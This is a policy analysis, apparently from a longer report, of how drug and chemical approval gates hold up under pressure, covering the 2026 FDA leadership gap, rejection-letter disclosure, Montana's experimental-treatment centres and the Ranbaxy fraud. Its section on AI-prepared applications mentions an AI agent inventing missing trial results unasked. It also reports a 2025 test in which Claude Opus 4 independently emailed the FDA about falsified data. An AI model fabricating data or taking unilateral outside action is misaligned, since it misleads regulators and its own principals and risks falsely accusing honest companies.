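| 2022 | Dispute over Aduhelm and unfinished trials | Earlier confirmatory trials | Tighter |

None of the looser laws abolished a gate. For 88 years, under governments of both parties, companies have had to go through the FDA before selling a new drug. Congress has instead changed how much evidence an applicant needs, how quickly officials should decide and who does the checking. This record gives good reason to expect the legal requirement to survive. It is a weaker guide to how demanding that requirement will be in any given decade, and a dozen laws are too few to establish a trend.

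Loosening the law doesn't always erode oversight, either. The 1992 changes brought HIV drugs to dying patients, and AIDS activists had fought for those changes at least as hard as the industry had. A legislature reacting to a disaster may well require too much, and loosening the law later can correct that.

The repairs worked best when people could see the harm and trace it. Thalidomide caused rare and unmistakable defects in thousands of babies within a few years. When an industrial chemical slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, the harm is much harder to see or trace, and Congress left most of the 1976 chemicals law alone for forty years. An alliance of groups with different aims can also bring reform without a single great disaster, as happened in 2016, but such alliances form slowly. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), manufacturers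 wanted a predictable and credible federal system, campaigners wanted transparency, and unions wanted safer workplaces.

Slow repair would matter more if AI speeds up research. Suppose a relaxed rule takes ten years to cause a recognisable disaster. If three times as many products go through in those years, three times as many doubtful ones will be in use before Congress acts.

### The pressure in 2026

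#### An FDA without a confirmed commissioner

The FDA has had no Senate-confirmed commissioner since Makary resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., served as acting commissioner. The president nominated Heidi Overton, a doctor, but she struggled to win enough Republican votes (CBS News, *Trump FDA nominee Heidi Overton struggling to win enough GOP support*), and the White House then withdrew her name (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, and the health department named Sara Brenner to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Brenner is a former FDA official and an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

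Seven months under acting leaders has a precedent, since Janet Woodcock served as acting commissioner for more than a year in 2021 and 2022. Drug reviews also continue, because the commissioner rarely signs individual approvals. But an acting commissioner lacks Senate confirmation and may be less willing to resist the secretary who chose her. The failed nomination also shows that the Senate remains a check, even when the president's party controls it.

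Some people want to make the FDA an independent agency, partly because of episodes such as Sebelius's intervention. That would protect it from the health secretary but not necessarily from companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent, and Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the closest the United States has to a proven case of regulatory capture.

#### The dispute over rejection letters

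Under Makary, the FDA began publishing its complete response letters, which explain why it won't yet approve a drug. It paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug maker. Josh Morrison, who runs a group that campaigns for trial volunteers, gives the history in *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader. The FDA confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later. In November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported an apparent second pause.

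The case for publication rests largely on a 2015 study by FDA researchers. They compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given. Without the letters, investors, doctors and patients in trials may think a drug failed on a technicality when reviewers doubted that it worked. Outsiders also can't tell whether the FDA holds every company to the same standard.

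Companies reply that the letters contain trade secrets. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing them for unapproved drugs breaks FDA regulations and administrative procedure law, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The petition's main procedural request was that companies get notice and a chance to contest what the agency blacked out. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he had decided against publication because removing confidential material would take too many staff.

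The FDA paused after an industry petition, which looks like corrosive capture, and the public probably did lose something. But the company may have been right about the law. The pause lasted longer than a notice procedure would seem to need, though confusion among the agency's changing leaders could explain that just as well as industry influence.

#### New chemicals and data centres

Both chambers of Congress drafted changes to the chemicals law early in 2026. The House draft would revise many parts of it, while the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). Manufacturers want the predictable timetable they have long asked for. They also want to be able to make an existing chemical from a different raw material without a new review. Some environmental groups say the 2016 law is still young and the courts have barely begun to interpret it.

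The EPA's power to charge fees was about to expire and nearly everyone wanted to renew it, which gave supporters of the drafts an opportunity to push for them. When funding expires on a fixed date, an industry gets a regular chance to ask for other changes in the renewal bill. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached and extended the fees only until 11 December 2026. The gate's rules stayed the same, but the EPA still can't count on the money it would need to hire reviewers.

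The EPA changed its priorities without new legislation, partly because of the AI boom. Since September 2025 it has moved new chemicals for large data centres, and for the chips and other parts inside them, toward the front of its review queue. The government and manufacturers see faster review as a matter of national competitiveness, since a missing chemical can hold up a chip factory.

In August 2026 Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United asked a federal appeals court to review the approval of two chemicals for chip-making. The groups' lawyers, quoted in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026), say the EPA allowed immediate use despite possible risks of cancer, nerve damage and "even sudden death", and that the agency admitted it lacked the information to calculate those risks. The file numbers show that the companies applied after 1 October 2025, so they waited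 less than eleven months for approval. In May, about two thirds of the EPA's pending notices had already waited more than a year.

The approvals require the companies to stop production after a set time unless they, or a consortium of manufacturers, have submitted certain test results. Industry can reasonably say that pooled testing produces better data than each firm would pay for alone, and that chip factories handle such substances under tight control. But workers may be exposed before anyone has the results. As with accelerated approval for drugs, the protection depends on whether the authority stops production when the tests are late or bad.

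A leaked training video suggests a similar attitude toward chemicals already on the market. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports that a senior EPA scientist told staff to study a chemical until the answer was affirmative and "when it passes, stop". Stopping after the first test saves time at little risk if that test is cautious and overstates exposure. Otherwise, the method will tend to find chemicals safe, because staff keep looking only while the answer is unfavourable.

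### What slows the erosion

Statutes are the strongest protection for approval gates. To abolish the drug approval gate, opponents would need the support of both chambers of Congress and the president, and in practice usually sixty votes in the Senate. But the difficulty of passing legislation, which stopped industry's chemical proposals in 2026, also delays improvements. An agency can also relax a gate considerably through its guidance and priorities, without asking Congress.

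Courts can enforce a statute when an agency's leaders would rather not. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the FDA to make emergency contraception available without a prescription or age limit, undoing the policy Sebelius had imposed. But courts can also narrow gates. In March 2024 an appeals court threw out two EPA orders, covering nine PFAS, against Inhance, which had treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983. The process can create PFAS, and the EPA had tried to stop it under its powers over significant new uses. The court held that a forty-year-old process wasn't new. It didn't reject the evidence of harm, and it left the EPA free to use the slower procedure for existing chemicals. In 2014 judges also ruled that the FDA had used the wrong procedure to revoke the Menaflex clearance.

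Access to the courts is also uneven. A company can nearly always sue over a refusal, because it has plainly lost something, but people who fear harm from an approval often can't sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors had no standing to challenge the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. Chemical approvals are easier to contest, as the August lawsuit shows, but campaign groups can afford only a few such cases.

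Career staff provide a check that doesn't require a lawsuit. They stay longer than political appointees and know the precedents. After the voucher scheme stalled, they took back control of its timetables. But their superiors can overrule them. In 2016 Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, approved Exondys 51 for a fatal muscle disease in boys, although her reviewers thought the main study, of twelve boys, was too weak. Parents had campaigned for the drug alongside the company, so it isn't obvious what the public interest required.

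Outsiders know about that disagreement because the FDA published the memos. The 2007 law requires it to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, and an official who must publicly explain an overruling has a reason to hesitate before making one. The statutory basis for publishing the reasons for refusals is less firm, which is why the agency could start, stop and restart publishing them within months.

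Companies have their own reasons to want approvals to be trusted. Doctors prescribe a new drug partly because the FDA has checked it, and a firm that has spent years on trials doesn't want to compete with one that skipped them. In 2023, after a Texas judge suspended the approval of mifepristone, hundreds of drug and biotechnology executives signed a letter defending the FDA's authority. Stigler would point out that established firms also gain when approval is expensive for newcomers. The executives' support was real, but they were defending approvals their companies already held, and many of those companies would welcome a faster review of their next drug.

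## Ways around a gate and what automated applicants change

A company that finds an approval gate too slow or too strict can lobby to change it or look for a way around it. Lawful ways around include using the exemptions for research chemicals and some software, and holding a drug's first trials in another country. In Montana, a drug company may also now be able to sell treatments the FDA hasn't approved. A company that commits fraud goes through the gate with false evidence, so the official has full legal powers but is judging a product that doesn't match its file.

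### Early trials that move abroad

China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services. By 2025 China had 31 per cent and the United States 27 per cent. The gap is wider in cancer research, where Clinical Trials Arena reports that China's share of new trials rose from 25 per cent in 2016 to 55 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 27 to 14 per cent.

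Most of this growth comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home, so it doesn't show that American trials have moved there. American companies that run a first human trial abroad more often choose Australia. For most trials there, an ethics committee reviews the plan and the company only has to notify the regulator. According to Duke Clinical Research Institute (2026), a trial there can begin less than seventy days after the company finalizes its plan. The institute also mentions moderate costs, a large tax incentive and a "remarkable safety record".

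HHS calls the thirty-day American wait for an FDA decision comparable to the waits in China and Australia, so these companies aren't escaping a slow decision. Most of the delay comes earlier. Companies take an average of 380 days from requesting an advisory meeting with the FDA to filing the application. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) compares that with 220 days in China. HHS thinks companies misunderstand what the FDA requires and run tests they don't yet need. Once the application takes effect, ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can add up to thirteen months.

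HHS (2026) announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June. Under the plan, the FDA will spell out what a first trial requires and sometimes accept safety tests in one animal species instead of two, which it believes could save companies six to twelve months. It may also require a single ethics board for trials at several hospitals. In a pilot, outside research institutions will help companies develop their applications and then assess them, though the FDA will still make the final decision. The pilot could save officials time, but the institutions will be badly placed to criticise applications they helped to write.

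Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, told Bilodeau (2026) in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* that faster rules won't fix poor planning. HHS itself cites a finding that companies could have wholly or partly avoided 45 per cent of the changes they made to trial plans.

#### Whether one country's gate still reaches the research

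A company that moves its trial abroad avoids the American gate for trials, but it still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States. The FDA can inspect foreign trial sites and reject their data. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly, largely because the main trial had enrolled patients only in China. Companies still apply, and HHS reports a projection that drugs from Chinese biotech companies will make up 35 per cent of FDA approvals by 2040 if current trends continue.

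A gate on experiments is much easier to avoid than a gate on sales, because a company learns as much from a trial wherever it takes place. American officials can't protect volunteers in another country. HHS writes that researchers in China can start human tests of some advanced treatments, such as gene therapies, if they have the interest and the funding, though with some loss of oversight and quality control. A government that wanted to require approval for AI-driven research with no product at the end would have even less leverage, because it couldn't threaten to block sales. It would need other countries to adopt similar rules.

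### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Since 2018, federal law has let some patients with life-threatening diseases try drugs that have completed phase 1 trials, without the FDA's permission. Montana's law is much broader. In principle, anyone who gives informed consent and can pay may have these drugs, including people hoping to live longer, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*. McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana’s post-Phase I drug access law* (2026) reports that Montana also lets manufacturers make a profit, while the federal routes let them recover only their direct costs.

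Montana's rules for licensed treatment centres took effect on 25 July 2026. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each centre to set up or hire a review board that includes a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. Members must not have a financial interest in the centre. They must approve each treatment plan and document that its risks and benefits are reasonable. The centre must report serious harms to the state within five days, and its agreement with each patient must include the text of the law that grants immunity from lawsuits.

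Montana has in effect built a small approval gate. The board can refuse, but the centre chooses the board, much as a European device maker chooses its notified body. The board must also judge benefits when the only human evidence may come from a phase 1 safety trial. According to *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, three prominent figures in longevity research have joined the first board. They may know the science well, but many people in that field think regulation is holding it back.

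The numbers are tiny so far. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September and quoted the investor Niklas Anzinger, who expected at least ten submissions over the following year. New Hampshire has been more cautious, and its legislature's *HB1734* (2026), as amended, would only set up a committee to study such centres.

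AI could make this route more popular. So far it seems to have improved drugs' results mainly in phase 1, and Montana allows access to drugs once they have completed that phase, though many go on to fail phase 2. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of unproven treatments, argues that right-to-try laws are a first step toward weakening the FDA. The case for early access is much weaker for a healthy person buying a drug to slow ageing than for a dying patient.

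Montana's law may not survive a legal challenge. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) lists open questions, including whether federal law overrides it, whether insurers will pay, and whether it could make recruiting patients for ordinary trials harder. If it does, the public could lose evidence from those trials as well as the review.

### The Ranbaxy fraud

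Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generic drugs, which are copies of drugs already on the market. In 2013 it pleaded guilty to seven federal crimes, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and making false statements to the government. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents to reconstruct what happened, though parts of the story rest on the whistleblower's account.

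The whistleblower was Dinesh Thakur, an engineer at Ranbaxy. In 2004 the World Health Organization inspected a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs and found identical results for different patients. Thakur's boss asked him to check the rest of the company's data. They found that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries involved some fabricated data, and the boss presented these findings to a committee of the board. In Brazil, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only 8 of 163 products. The boss resigned within days of presenting the findings, and Thakur left the following April.

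This timeline combines Eban's account with FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | FDA inspectors find nothing wrong at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory |
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to regulators |
| February 2006 | FDA inspectors return and find serious problems |
| June 2006 | The FDA stops considering new applications for drugs made there |
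| February 2007 | Investigators search Ranbaxy's American headquarters |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs from two factories |
| February 2009 | The FDA announces that Paonta Sahib falsified data in drug applications |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy comes under a court-enforced agreement with outside audits |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty |

Nearly eight years passed between Thakur's first message and the guilty plea, and Eban found evidence that misconduct continued well into 2009. The FDA approved six more Ranbaxy products in the nine months after Thakur made contact. In 2011 it let the company keep the exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and sales of that generic brought in $600 million in six months. The settlement totaled $500 million, including a $150 million criminal penalty, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer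 Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. The FDA told Eban it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

#### What exposed it

The two inspections of Paonta Sahib show how much an insider's information helped. In 2004 the inspectors passed the factory. Fourteen months later, after Thakur had told the FDA where to look, they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and kept drug samples with no record of what they were. They found this even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice and Thakur had warned that managers were at the factory producing missing documents. Conditions may have got worse between the visits, but the tip seems the more likely explanation for the different results.

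Original records also mattered. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious when the company's data on two drugs matched the data for the brand-name versions almost perfectly. She repeatedly asked for the underlying results but never received them. A reviewer who sees only a summary would not get that kind of warning.

Testing the drugs themselves was less decisive. The FDA's commissioner said the agency had let sales continue because the samples it tested met specifications, although its inspectors had found that one acne drug broke down well before its expiry date. Sample tests can protect patients from a bad batch, but they may not reveal a false application, because a pill can contain the right dose even if someone invented the test results in its file.

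### When AI prepares the application

An applicant can use AI to write an application, analyse the data, answer the authority's questions and revise the application in response. Most of this is honest, and clearer applications would help reviewers. The amount of evidence varies considerably across three of the possible harms.

| Possible harm | Observed so far | Only feared at product gates |
|---|---|---|
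| Filings become cheap to write and tailor | Surges of scientific papers and grant applications | A similar surge of drug, device or chemical applications |
| False data become easier to make | Researchers have made a false dataset as a demonstration | An approval based on trial data that AI invented |
| Responsibility becomes harder to place | A company and some lawyers have pointed to AI when their statements proved false | A false application for which nobody is answerable |

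In a 2023 demonstration, eye specialists in Italy had an AI model generate a fake dataset that favoured one operation over another. Statisticians who examined the dataset found signs that it was artificial. Today's models are much better, so regulators shouldn't count on finding such signs.

Fraud doesn't require AI. RAPS's *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs* mentions a recent warning over falsified laboratory data, and nothing suggests AI was involved. But Ranbaxy needed many people to produce its false files, and Thakur said the practice was common knowledge among senior managers. Any of these people could have reported it. If one manager and a set of AI agents can prepare an application, far fewer people will know what is wrong with it. An agent might also invent a missing result without being asked, and then nobody would know.

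### A person who answers for the file

American rules require the applicant or an authorised representative to sign a drug application, and a foreign company also needs a countersignature from an agent in the United States. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. Courts and tribunals have so far not accepted the excuse that a machine made the mistake. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

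Lawyers have kept citing invented cases in their filings, so a signature is better at establishing who is responsible for a mistake than at preventing it. The word "knowingly" also leaves a gap, because a signatory who never looked at the raw data may not have known it was false. Food and drug law is stricter about some other offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended it.

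A legislature could apply a similar rule to the data in applications. An executive would then have good reason to have someone check the AI's output. The rule should spare a signatory who made serious checks and was still deceived by a contractor, or honest people will refuse to sign. It would also help to require that the signatory can explain the file without AI, as in the comprehension audits Bodkin and colleagues propose.

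### Evidence outside the file

If AI can make an entire application consistent, reviewers can infer less from its consistency. Inspectors have to compare the file with things the applicant doesn't control, such as hospitals' own patient records, or can't easily recreate, such as stored blood samples and the logs of laboratory instruments. Even a small random check is useful. If a tenth of a trial's patients didn't exist, tracing 30 patients chosen at random to their hospitals would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one invented patient. If only one patient in a hundred was invented, the chance would be 26 per cent, so the check could still miss small falsifications.

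Inspection is weakest abroad, where more of the evidence now comes from. Eban reported that in 2009 regulators inspected 11 per cent of foreign drug factories and 40 per cent of American ones. Foreign visits could last less than a week and came with weeks of notice, while visits in the United States could last six weeks and were unannounced. The FDA said in 2025 that it would make more unannounced foreign inspections.

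Registering a trial in advance also makes fraud harder. The company publicly states which hospitals will take part, how many patients it will enrol and what it will measure. Afterwards it can't easily invent a trial, hide a failed one or switch to a measure that happened to improve. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that, among large government-funded trials in heart disease, 17 of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed too, and the earlier trials weren't fraudulent, but researchers probably had less room to choose a flattering result after registration became standard. American law still allows companies to register up to 21 days after the first patient joins and exempts phase 1 trials, though closing both gaps would add little work.

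#### Protecting the people who know

Thakur eventually received more than $48 million under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. But he went almost two years without a lawyer, and paid for a guard outside his home because he feared for his family. Few employees would take that risk for an uncertain reward many years later. A confidential channel, early legal help and quick action against retaliation would probably bring in more reports than a larger reward.

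Whistleblower laws do little if no employee has seen the data. Regulators could require companies to give named staff access to the original results and to keep unaltered logs of what their AI systems did. The AI itself might also report fraud. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it emailed the FDA about falsified trial data. This was a test, and a model with partial information could easily accuse an honest company. An applicant intending fraud could also choose a different model.

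### Places a product has to pass

A drug needs a factory and, if the factory is abroad, a way through customs, so the FDA could stop 30 Ranbaxy drugs at the border nearly five years before the company pleaded guilty. It later barred two more of the company's Indian factories from supplying the United States, one in 2013 and one in 2014. Insurers also limit how many people can buy an unapproved drug in Montana, because they usually won't pay for one. Liability insurers could demand independent checks of trial data, although Montana's grant of immunity gives them less reason to.

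Physical products do get past these controls. RAPS reports that the FDA has cited Amazon and other online sellers over products the agency had never evaluated. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* describes warnings to more than two dozen telehealth companies that marketed pharmacy-made versions of weight-loss drugs without authorisation. But these sellers had to advertise, take payment and ship something, so an inspector can buy the product, test it and trace the sender.

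Software is harder to stop. A copy costs almost nothing and can cross a border without passing through customs, and the developer can change the program after approval. If officials block one website, users can download the same program from another. Medical software still has some control points, because hospitals buy it through contracts, app stores can remove it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. An AI model that a company uses only for its own research passes through none of these points, so an official would have to go inside the company to find it.
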